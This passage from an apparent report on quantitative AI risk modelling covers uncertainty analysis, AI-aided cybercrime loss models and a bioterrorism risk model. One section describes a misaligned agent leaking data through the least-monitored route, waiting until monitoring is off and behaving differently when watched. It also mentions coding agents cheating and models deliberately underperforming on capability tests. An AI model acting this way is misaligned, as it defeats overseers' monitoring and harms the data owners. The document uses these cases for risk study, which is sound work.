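A static model stops at the second row. It predicts 80 successful attacks, which is too low if the higher profits attract more criminals and too high if companies then improve their defences enough to bring profits back to their old level. If criminals adopt AI within months and companies take years to respond, losses could rise sharply before they fall. Even in the last row, companies have to pay for the better defences, a cost of AI that the number of successful attacks doesn't include. SaferAI's models assume static defences, which is one reason Fabien Roger complains that they leave out how criminals and companies respond.

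AI could also help attackers choose between attacks. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who finds out in advance whether B will work raises their chance of success from 60% to 72%, although neither attack has become easier. A test of how much an AI model helps people carry out one attack would miss this. An attacker who can research both attacks gives up 28% of the time and succeeds the other 72%. Brown and Cox suggest that the defender's risk is lowest in this case because the attacker sometimes gives up, but the chance of a successful attack is the same as when the attacker researches only B.

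### A misaligned AI as a fault or an adversary

*An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) represents an unintentional threat as a chance event and an attacker as a decision-maker. An AI agent that acts against its users' wishes could fit either description, and the analyst's choice between them changes the risk calculation.

A company's agent could leak confidential data by three routes. The company's monitoring misses 1% of leaks on each of the first two routes and 25% on the third. If leaks are accidents spread evenly over the routes, the monitoring misses 9% of them. An agent that wants to leak data and knows the miss rates will use the third route and escape detection 25% of the time. The analyst should therefore use the average miss rate for accidents and the maximum for an adversary. Better monitoring of the first route would help a little against accidents but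 not at all against this agent.

An adversary can also choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough. If a monitoring system is off for one hour in every hundred, most accidental leaks will happen while it is on, but a patient agent will wait until it is off. Years without an incident would then be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

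An analyst who is unsure whether an agent is faulty or an adversary can include both possibilities, but has to allow for different numbers of attempts. If there is a 10% chance that the agent is an adversary, the average miss rate rises only from 9% to 10.6%. But if an adversary would make ten attempts a year and a faulty agent would have one accident, the expected number of undetected leaks is (0.9 × 1 × 0.09) + (0.1 × 10 × 0.25) = 0.33 a year, with about three-quarters coming from the adversary.

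*Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies adversarial risk analysis to insiders. Like an AI agent, an insider already has access to the system. The analyst must estimate what the insider wants and how likely the insider thinks each action is to succeed. These estimates are harder to make for an AI, because experience of human motives may be a poor guide. But a company can run the same agent thousands of times in situations that differ only in whether monitoring appears to be on, which it cannot do with an employee.

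Modelling an agent as an adversary can be useful even if it has no secret plan. The coding agents in Vaid's experiments cheated far more often when they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, so their failures depended on what the safeguards let through. An average failure rate may be good enough for an agent that breaks the rules in 2% of runs whether or not monitoring appears to be on. But the analyst should treat an agent as an adversary if it breaks the rules in 0.1% of runs when monitoring appears to be on and 5% when it appears to be off. Equal rates are less conclusive, because an agent that recognised the test could behave well in both conditions.

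## Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

The company's event tree gives 0.001 permanent data losses a year. It would give the same answer whether the reviewer's 10% error rate came from 1,000 tests or from a guess. To show how far off the answer could be, analysts assign each uncertain input a range of values and calculate the range of the result.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that would remain even if the analyst knew every rate exactly. If the company knew that it would lose data once in 1,000 years on average, it still could not predict whether a loss would happen this year. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. The company does not know whether its reviewer wrongly approves 5% or 20% of destructive commands, but it could find out by testing.

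Epistemic uncertainty is why a probability may need its own distribution. If 10,000 companies with the same agent and safeguards are each known to lose data 0.001 times a year, independently of one another, they will usually have 5 to 15 losses a year in total. If the true frequency might instead be 0.0002 or 0.005, the expected total is either 2 or 50. Adding more companies does not average out this uncertainty, because they all share the same unknown frequency. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn that a shared lack of knowledge can make random events dependent, and that analysts may miss this if they model the uncertainty wrongly.

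They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, so the label depends partly on the modeller. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, part of a review of methods for estimating earthquake hazards, goes further and shows that the choice of model can also affect the results. An analyst can treat earthquakes near a site as random events or as the product of particular faults in unknown positions. Both models give about the same average hazard, but the second has far more epistemic uncertainty and therefore a different median.

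The same thing can happen with software. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this year's version of the agent has a flaw. The company's yearly risk of losing data is 1% with the flaw and 0.01% without it. An analyst who treats the flaw as a matter of chance reports a single probability, (0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 0.01%), or about 0.11%. Another analyst reasons that the flaw is either there or not, and reports a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%. The mean is still about 0.11%, but the median is 0.01%, less than a tenth of the first analyst's figure.

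### Six levels of detail

In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) describes six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The table below applies them to the coding agent, using the summary by Touzet and colleagues and the earlier assumption that a permanent loss costs $20 million.

| Level | What the analyst reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard exists | The agent can delete customer data |
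| 1 | The worst case | It deletes all customer data and every backup |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | It deletes the largest database it normally works on |
| 3 | A best estimate | 0.001 losses a year, or $20,000 |
| 4 | One exceedance curve | The yearly chance of losing at least $1 million, $5 million, $20 million and so on |
| 5 | A family of exceedance curves | One curve for each expert, or for each plausible set of failure rates |

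A level 4 curve combines chance with lack of knowledge. At level 5, the gaps between the curves show how much the analyst doesn't know. Touzet and colleagues recommend aiming for the higher levels in high-stakes decisions about AI, but Paté-Cornell notes that a thorough analysis can be complex and costly. An analyst can reasonably stop at the first level that settles the decision. For example, if the agent works only on a disposable test copy, the worst case is tolerable, so the analyst doesn't need a curve.

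Many evaluations of AI systems stop at level 3. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang et al., 2026) reviewed tests of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Analysts usually reach levels 4 and 5 with Monte Carlo simulation, which has four steps:

1. Choose a distribution for each uncertain input.
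2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Calculate the result as if those values were exact.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times and sort the results.

For the coding agent, we can keep the 20 destructive commands a year fixed and give each safeguard's failure probability a lognormal distribution. This means the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. The medians are the original 5%, 10% and 1%, and each 95th percentile is three times the median. The reviewer's error rate, for example, has a 90% chance of being between 3.3% and 30%.

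Three draws might look like this:

| Check misses | Reviewer approves | Backups fail | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 14% | 0.8% | 0.0007 |
| 9% | 22% | 1.5% | 0.0059 |
| 6% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.0002 |

These draws are independent, so a high value for one safeguard doesn't make high values for the others more likely. But the company may have taken all three rates from tests that were easier than real use, and then all three would be too low. The next table compares independent draws with draws in which the errors in the three rates rise and fall together.

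| Losses a year | Independent errors | Errors that rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.00015 | 0.00004 |
| Median | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Mean | 0.002 | 0.0074 |
| 95th percentile | 0.0067 | 0.027 |

Both columns use the same three distributions and have the same median, but the second has a much wider range and almost four times the mean. When the errors are independent, a low value for one safeguard often offsets a high value for another, and all three exceed their 95th percentiles only once in 8,000 draws, compared with once in 20 when the errors move together. Assuming independence therefore makes the result look more certain than the inputs justify.

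The effect grows with the number of inputs. If a model multiplies ten inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three, the 95th percentile is 32 times the median when the errors are independent and 59,000 times the median when they are perfectly correlated. Real models fall in between. A very narrow range is suspicious in a model with many uncertain steps, and one published model of loss of control reports such a range.

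This problem differs from common-cause failure, because the safeguards could fail independently on every command even if the company's estimates of their failure rates were all too low or all too high.

In this example, about three in 10,000 draws from the lognormal distribution put the reviewer's error rate above 100%. Capping the rate barely changes the results. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem in SaferAI's cybercrime models by using beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attacks, they use a beta distribution stretched between a minimum and a maximum.

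Murray and colleagues' simulations also vary only the inputs and leave out chance variation from year to year. The resulting range is for average yearly damage, and the damage in any one year could fall well outside it. An analyst can include this variation with a two-level simulation, which draws a set of rates and simulates many years with those rates. Murray and colleagues left it out to keep the models simple. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

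### Linking the inputs

When an analyst knows why several errors would be correlated, they can add the cause to the model. For the coding agent, each run could first draw a value for how misleading the agent's summaries are, then draw failure rates for the check and the reviewer that depend on that value.

If the cause is unclear, the analyst can use a copula, a function that links separate distributions without changing any of them. The computer draws three correlated numbers from bell curves, converts each to a percentile, and looks each one up in the distribution for the check, the reviewer or the backups. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the coding agent's 90% range is about 0.00007 to 0.015 losses a year, with a mean of 0.0038.

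Choosing the right copula can be difficult, as Touzet and colleagues point out. The Gaussian (bell-curve) copula makes very extreme values almost independent, even when ordinary values are strongly correlated. This is a serious weakness if disasters happen mainly when many things go wrong at once.

Murray and colleagues took all the inputs for each run from one expert instead of using copulas. This preserves some of the correlation between inputs, because an expert who is pessimistic about one safeguard is often pessimistic about the rest. Suppose an optimist halves all three of the company's failure rates and a pessimist doubles them. The optimist's model gives 0.000125 losses a year and the pessimist's gives 0.008, for an average of 0.0041. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each input, the average would be 0.002.

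This does not help with errors that all the experts share. SaferAI's experts base their estimates on what AI models can do in tests. If the testers did not bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately underperformed, every estimate would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect including this possibility to matter more than any other input.

### Mean, median or upper bound

Suppose a backup service that would prevent almost all permanent losses costs $50,000 a year. Whether it seems worth buying depends on which figure the analyst multiplies by the $20 million cost of a loss:

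| Figure used | Independent errors | Errors that rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Mean | $40,000 | $148,000 |
| 95th percentile | $134,000 | $540,000 |

The company would reject the service if it used the median and buy it if it used the 95th percentile. If it used the mean, the decision would depend on whether the errors were independent.

The mean is usually the right figure for this kind of decision because it determines what the company should expect to pay. It also does not depend on which uncertainties the analyst labels epistemic. The median usefully describes a typical estimate, but a few extreme draws hardly affect it, however bad they are. When the errors move together, the worst 5% of draws contribute about 64% of the mean. The mean therefore depends heavily on the part of the distribution the analyst knows least about, so it is best to report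 the range alongside it.

The National Academies describe an exception to using the current mean, which applies when the mean may change during the life of a project. The decision should then allow for that possibility, because a rise in the estimate can cost more than a fall would save. For example, a company that builds its systems around the agent may have to rebuild them if new evidence triples the estimated risk, but would save little if the estimate fell. AI models change so quickly that this exception will often apply.

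An upper bound is appropriate for a promise, such as a developer's claim that the risk is below a legal limit. The bound should be calculated on the final result, because using a cautious value for every input compounds the caution, as happened in the Apollo estimates. Using the 95th percentile for each safeguard gives 0.027 losses a year, but only about one in 450 draws exceeds that figure in the simulation with independent errors. Even a correctly calculated upper bound covers only the scenarios in the model.

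Upper bounds are also a poor way to compare risks, because they can rank a small, poorly understood risk above a large, familiar one. A developer who can choose which figure to report has an incentive to choose the lowest. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, call this kind of choice "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability.

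### When no single distribution is defensible

Sometimes an analyst can defend a range but not a distribution within it. Suppose the company knows only that the reviewer's error rate is between 3% and 30%. It can run the simulation once with 3% and once with 30%, keeping the lognormal distributions for the check and the backups and drawing from them independently. The two results are probability bounds, which put the median between 0.0003 and 0.003 losses a year and the 95th percentile between 0.0014 and 0.014.

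The expected loss is then between about $9,000 and $94,000 a year. This range would be enough to decide whether to buy the backup service if it cost $5,000 or $100,000, but not if it cost $50,000.

Bounds can also account for unknown dependence. Cooke (2014) notes in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change* that if six statements each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anything from 0 to 80%. If the company knew only the three safeguards' separate failure rates, the chance that all three fail on the same command could be anything from 0 to 1%. The upper bound would mean 0.2 losses a year, 200 times the original estimate.

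Cooke, who developed the classical model for weighting experts, opposes replacing probabilities with intervals. He argues that when experts give different intervals, nobody can tell the good ones from the bad, so any method of combining them is arbitrary. He also cites the NRC's 1983 guide to PRA, which accepts simple ranges for some purposes but warns that carrying them through an analysis generally gives unrealistically wide results. Bounds are most useful for checking whether the decision is the same at both ends. If it is, the company does not need to argue about the distribution. Otherwise, it needs more evidence about the reviewer.

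### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. In the coding-agent model, the three safeguards contribute equally because each is uncertain by a factor of three. If the company had never tried to restore its backups, so that their failure rate was uncertain by a factor of ten, the 95th percentile would rise to 0.016 losses a year, assuming independent errors.

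| What the company measures exactly | 95th percentile, if the median does not change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.016 |
| The reviewer's error rate | 0.013 |
| The backups' failure rate | 0.0047 |

The company should therefore test the backups first, although they fail less often than the check or the reviewer. Murray and colleagues use sensitivity analysis in a similar way to decide which inputs need more study. They expect quantities such as the number of attacks to be the top priority, because these have no natural upper limit. Analysts should also test their assumptions. In the original model, assuming that errors move together instead of independently raised the 95th percentile fourfold, while tripling any one failure rate raised it threefold.

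Some conclusions hold even though the total is very uncertain. For example, putting the backups out of the agent's reach would cut the risk by 40%, whatever the error rates of the check and the reviewer. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, quotes guidance that uncertainty may affect the ranking of options less than it affects the absolute risk. He adds that the options have to be closely comparable, as two routes for a new road are. Comparing road and rail for moving dangerous goods, however, may require different models with different errors.

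### Updating after new evidence

Bayesian updating combines an earlier estimate (the prior) with new evidence to give a revised estimate (the posterior). For an error rate, the arithmetic is simple if the prior is a beta distribution. The company might treat its 10% estimate for the reviewer as if it had seen 2 errors in 20 commands, which gives a 90% range of about 2% to 23%. It then adds 80 imitation destructive commands to the queue, and the reviewer wrongly approves two. The combined count is 4 errors in 100, so the new estimate is 4%, with a 90% range of 1.4% to 7.7%. With the other rates unchanged, the estimate for permanent losses falls from 0.001 to 0.0004 a year.

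If the reviewer had made no errors in the 80 tests, the new estimate would be 2 in 100, or 2%. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only the observed rate could claim a probability of zero for any harm that has not yet happened, and would have a reason to collect as little data as possible. Using a prior or a confidence bound prevents this, although a developer could still choose a favourable prior. For 80 tests without errors, the confidence bound is nearly 4%.

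The company can also update its estimate for permanent losses directly. In the simulation with independent errors, a first year without a loss lowers the mean of 0.002 by less than 1%, because a loss was unlikely. A loss in that year would raise the mean to about 0.007, because a loss is much more likely if the safeguards are worse than the company thought. If the company had treated 0.001 as exact, it would have to attribute the loss to bad luck and leave the estimate unchanged.

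## Models that turn benchmark scores into yearly cyberattack losses

Cybercrime was a natural place to try these methods on AI. Attacks on companies are common enough to leave some records, and most of the damage is financial, so a model can express it in dollars.

Companies were estimating cyberattack losses long before those estimates included AI. The best-developed method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Jackson and colleagues describe FAIR as dividing the risk into how often attackers try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a success costs. If a company expects 12 attempts a year, 3% of attempts succeed and a success costs $500,000, its expected loss is $180,000 a year. Analysts normally enter a range for each factor and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

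FAIR works best when attackers stay much the same from year to year. If a new AI model made criminals better at breaking into networks, the company would need to raise the 3%, but FAIR has no way of working out by how much. SaferAI designed its method to fill this gap. Murray and colleagues set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
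2. Break each scenario into factors that multiply to give the yearly damage.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help.
4. Choose a risk indicator for each factor, such as a benchmark.
5. Ask experts what the factor would be if AI reached a given score on that benchmark.
6. Combine the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation.

FAIR usually covers one organisation, while each of SaferAI's nine models covers all attacks of one kind. The attacks range from amateurs altering invoices so that a company pays the wrong account to state hackers stealing weapons designs. The other models cover ransomware, data theft, stolen passwords, floods of traffic that knock websites offline, and sabotage of electricity networks.

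### A ransomware model, step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the full workings for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. A gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its files and encrypts the originals. It then demands money to unlock the files and to keep the copies private. The yearly damage is:

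number of gangs × attempts per gang × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs targeted companies of this size, that 40% of those used both threats, and that 29% of those broke in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about ten gangs. The evidence for some of these percentages is weak, and the model's range is one to 40 gangs.

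Three rough methods put the number of attempts at 150, 350 and 400 per gang per year, and the researchers settled on 200. For the chance of success, they split the attack into steps and estimated each one on the condition that the step before it had succeeded:

| Step | Most likely chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious software | 50% |
| Gain wider access rights | 70% |
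| Find the important systems | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather valuable files | 90% |
| Stay in contact with the hacked machines | 90% |
| Copy the files out | 85% |
| Encrypt the originals | 80% |

Multiplying the nine figures gives 6.4%. This is exact if an attacker can complete each step only after completing all the earlier ones. Real attackers repeat steps or take them in a different order, so the result is an approximation.

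The researchers assumed that 30% of victims pay a ransom averaging $550,000, which comes to an average of $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, for a total of about $0.8 million. The baseline risk is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year.

These inputs imply about 13 successful attacks per gang per year, or 1.3 per member, but the records the researchers collected suggested three or four per person. Raising the number of attempts to match those records would nearly triple the baseline. The model's ransom payments are closer to reported figures. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as these gangs do in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with a reported $813 million in 2024. However, ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model, so this comparison does not test the rest.

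### Adding AI

SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as risk indicators. Cybench is the set of hacking puzzles from its earlier malware study, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that an AI model has to find, exploit or repair. The researchers tied each factor to one of the two benchmarks and asked for estimates at several levels of difficulty.

They report results for two levels. The first represents the best AI of late 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The second is a hypothetical AI that can reliably solve everything in both. For the ransomware scenario, the most likely values are:

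| | No useful AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly damage | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |

With late-2025 AI, no single factor doubles, but the combined changes make the damage two and a half times as large. An attack's chance of success rises by about 70% because several steps each become slightly easier.

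The bottom row shows how the model works, but it is not SaferAI's estimate. Every input has a wide, lopsided range, so multiplying the most likely values does not give the most likely total. In SaferAI's simulation, the most likely total with late-2025 AI is $103 million. The $102 million baseline is a simple product, so the fair comparison is with the $258 million, which is also a simple product. Comparing the baseline with the simulated total would wrongly suggest that AI made almost no difference.

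The simulated range is also very wide. With late-2025 AI, the model gives a 90% chance that average yearly damage lies between $9 million and $1.75 billion.

### Human experts and simulated ones

The values for AI in the table came from simulated experts. SaferAI also approached 43 human experts and asked nine of them the same questions about this scenario over two rounds. Covering this one scenario with human experts cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks, so SaferAI relied on simulated experts for the other eight scenarios.

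The researchers simulated the experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five fictional security specialists with different backgrounds. They prompted it with the baseline figures and asked it to work out what solving each benchmark task would involve before making an estimate. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Even small errors compound, so if the estimates for five steps were all 6% too low, the estimated chance of success would be more than a quarter too low. For quantities, such as the number of gangs, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower than the human ones. As a result, the human experts' figures gave a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large.

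The comparison measures only how well Claude imitates nine people, so nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. One of those people gave a figure for AI-aided attackers that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

Some of the simulated experts' estimates fell as the AI in the question improved, although the prompts said that the better AI could also do all the easier tasks. For example, their most likely value for the chance of getting malicious software to run was 61.2% with late-2025 AI and 60.1% with AI that solved both benchmarks. Their estimates may have depended more on how relevant a task was than on how hard it was. The human experts' estimates rose more steadily, but these experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to raise their figures each time.

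### Results from the nine models

Late-2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that solved both benchmarks increased it further. The researchers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so seven in nine is not an estimate of the share of all cybercrime that AI helps with.

The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by state hackers, where expected damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the formula for the mean. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI used a distribution with a mean of (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the minimum, *m* the most likely value and *b* the maximum. If the baseline damage per attack runs from zero to $10 million and is most likely to be $1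 million, the mean is $2.3 million. If a simulated expert then narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean drops to $1 million, even though the most likely damage is still $1 million. The researchers found that the simulated experts often narrowed lopsided ranges in this way.

The amateur invoice fraud had the largest increase with late-2025 AI, but otherwise the models did not consistently favor either unskilled or skilled attackers. They also gave no clear sign that AI would shift ransomware gangs from small companies to large ones.

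SaferAI divided the increase among the factors that caused it. When factors multiply, each one's share depends on which comes first. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the baseline of $102 million becomes $408 million. Doubling the attempts adds $102 million if it happens first but $204 million if it happens second. Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging over every possible order. SaferAI applied them to the logarithm of the risk, which turns multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters and each doubling is credited with half the increase.

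For the late-2025 figures in the ransomware table, this method attributes 59% of the increase to the chance of success, 20% to the number of gangs, 13% to the damage and 8% to the number of attempts. SaferAI's own shares differ because SaferAI uses means. No factor was consistently the most important across the nine models, and the number of attempts never ranked first.

SaferAI suggests that defenders could use such results to decide where to concentrate. Each factor's share of the increase is an uncertain guide, because in a model that multiplies its factors, halving any one of them halves the risk. The number of attempts accounts for only 8% of the increase, but halving it would prevent as much damage as halving the chance of success. Defenders also need to know how much each measure would cost.

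In dollar terms, the uncertainty generally grew as AI improved. In the ransomware model with simulated experts, the top of the 90% range rose from $1.75 billion to $2.9 billion. The bottom rose by a larger factor, from $9 million to $30 million, so the ratio of top to bottom fell from about 200 to about 100. The human experts' results became more prone to extreme values even after the researchers adjusted for scale, as one would expect when people are asked about AI that does not exist yet.

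### The Berkeley network

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the limits that AI companies had set for themselves in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Most of these limits describe what a model can do, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", without specifying how much harm would follow or how likely it is. The group proposes using a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that AI has pushed a cyber risk past a level set as intolerable. Crossing that level could trigger an audit or a pause in releasing the model.

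The group uses the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. AI can make the messages more convincing, tailor them to each victim and send far more of them, but it can also help defenders catch them. The group turns these effects into measurable variables and connects them in a network, but does not propose a single definitive threshold.

Including defences in a model can greatly change its result. In a hypothetical case, AI raises the share of phishing messages that fool someone from 10% to 20%. If 60% of companies install an AI filter that stops three-quarters of the otherwise successful messages, the overall share is (0.4 × 20%) + (0.6 × 5%) = 11%, close to the original 10%. A model that left out the filter would give 20%.

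Jackson and colleagues, who include people who had worked on each approach, compared the two in their paper on the 2026 workshop. SaferAI's models describe particular attacks in detail, which helps a company see where an attack is most likely to fail. The Berkeley network includes less of this detail so that it can show how attackers, AI and defences affect one another. SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but simple ones in which each step depends only on the previous step and a benchmark score. If two groups modelled the same threat in these two ways, their results would be difficult to compare.

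### How far the models can be trusted

SaferAI says that its figures are illustrative and advises against using them directly for decisions. One reason is that the benchmarks often have little to do with the factors they are meant to predict. For example, the estimated size of a ransom depends on Cybench scores because some Cybench puzzles involve encryption, though the researchers concede that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. The largest increase was in the invoice fraud, which depends on deception, yet neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. That result therefore reflects the simulated experts' general view of AI more than the scores.

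The workshop participants thought benchmarks can show whether a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. They broadly agreed that each risk scenario needs its own tests.

The scores are also out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in late 2025. By December 2026 the leading AI models were far more capable, and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The last column, for AI that solves both benchmarks, is probably a better guide to them than the late-2025 column. Once an AI can solve every task, the risk model gives the same estimate however much the AI improves.

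The models assume that every attacker in a scenario has full use of the AI. SaferAI left out developers' safeguards because determined users could still get round them, but says the models could include them as another factor. If safeguards kept half of the ransomware gangs from using late-2025 AI, yearly damage would be about $180 million, halfway between the $258 million estimated with full use of the AI and the $102 million baseline that would remain even with perfect safeguards.

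The models also assume that companies' defences stay the same. SaferAI argues that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, but this justifies the assumption only for short forecasts. The Berkeley network can include better defences, but an ordinary Bayesian network cannot represent attackers and defenders responding to each other in a loop.

Treating the factors as independent can also distort the estimate. A gang with limited time must choose between attacking more companies and preparing each attack more carefully. An expert who estimates the number of attacks and their success rate separately may assume that AI increases both, and so count the same saved hours twice. SaferAI captures some of the links between factors by using one expert's answers throughout each run and by tying several factors to the same benchmark. Estimating every link directly would be a large task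 because ten inputs form 45 pairs.

Each attack in the model either succeeds completely or does no damage. In the ransomware baseline, about 1,870 of the 2,000 yearly attempts fail. If cleaning up after a failed attempt cost an average of $20,000, the failed attempts would add about $37 million to the yearly loss of $102 million.

SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real losses, which would show how much these simplifications matter. Murray and colleagues argue that a numerical model is at least easier to prove wrong, because if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, something needs correcting. Smaller effects could be hard to see. In one industry survey that SaferAI used, the average cost of recovering from ransomware fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. That drop would easily hide a 12% rise in damage per attack, which is the model's estimate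 of the effect of late-2025 AI. Incident records also seldom show whether the attackers used AI, and as more criminals adopt it, there will be fewer attacks without AI to use for estimating a baseline.

Individual cases can still reveal problems with the model. The Berkeley group describes one that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent in a campaign to extort 17 organisations in a month. The ten-person gangs in SaferAI's model succeed about 13 times a year without AI, and roughly 24 times with late-2025 AI. The criminal's campaign was a simpler kind of attack, and it came to light partly because it was so unusual. But it suggests that AI could increase the number of attempts by far more than the 8% in the model.

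In the second case, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. One campaign is not enough to estimate a success rate, but this one is hard to reconcile with the simulated experts' estimate that AI of that period would make state espionage slightly less effective.

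## Models of bioterrorism and computer worms with AI help

SaferAI's models estimate an attacker's chance of success from a benchmark score, though the two are often only weakly related. GovAI, a research non-profit, has published two models that start from a more direct measure of what attackers could do. Each assumes a study has found that AI enables a certain share of people to do something dangerous, and estimates how much this would raise the yearly risk.

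### From a laboratory trial to a yearly risk

Righetti models one kind of bioterrorism, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. The model leaves out states, larger groups and germs that do not spread between people, so it covers only part of the risk. It multiplies six inputs:

number of people × share able to make a virus in a laboratory × share who would overcome the practical obstacles outside it × share who would try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

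In the main AI scenario, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti changes the inputs as follows:

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
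|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |

An attack has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average. Neither figure changes in this scenario.

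Righetti's summary table mislabels its third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The main text calls these figures success rates and explains why biologists have the higher one. With the rounded inputs, the correct reading gives a yearly epidemic risk of 1.4% with AI, while the label would give 2.4%. The figure for the two less expert groups also differs between the summary (33%), later tables (26%) and the prose (50%).

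The evidence for the inputs varies widely in quality. Righetti could count the graduates from education statistics, but had to estimate the practical obstacles by analogy. One estimate uses a failure rate of about 30% for unfamiliar, complex tasks, taken from HEART, a British technique for estimating human error. At that rate, the chance of completing four such tasks in a row would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. Sophisticated heists suggest an upper bound of 78%, and plots to assassinate American presidents suggest a lower bound of 6%.

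The share who would try is even harder to estimate. Past interest in biological weapons suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and presidential assassination attempts suggest about 0.1. Some survey respondents gave figures as high as 100, which Righetti thought unreasonable. Public records may also miss many cases. They show about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, while some specialists believe that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

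Righetti ran the model as a Monte Carlo simulation, with these medians and 90% ranges:

| Scenario | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| AI also helps to discover a dangerous virus | 1.3% (0.17% to 15%) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

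The ranges span about two orders of magnitude, and the top of the baseline range is above the median with AI. This overlap doesn't mean that AI might make no difference, because many of the same unknowns affect both scenarios. For example, if more people want to attempt an attack than Righetti thinks, both figures are too low.

### Checking the arithmetic

Multiplying the rounded inputs gives a baseline epidemic risk of 0.17% a year, close to the simulated 0.15%. But multiplying that risk by 2.5 million deaths gives 4,300 deaths a year, more than twice the reported 2,000. With AI, the same calculation gives 34,000 deaths a year, compared with the reported 14,000.

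The main reason is that 2.5 million is a mean, while the reported results are medians. Righetti's range for the size of an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million deaths. If the distribution is lognormal, its median is 1 million, and a few very large epidemics raise the mean. Using 1 million in the multiplication gives about 1,700 deaths at baseline and 14,000 with AI, close to the simulated medians.

The mean, which matters more for spending decisions, is about four times the median for lognormal distributions as wide as Righetti's. Expected deaths would then be roughly 8,000 a year at baseline and 56,000 with AI.

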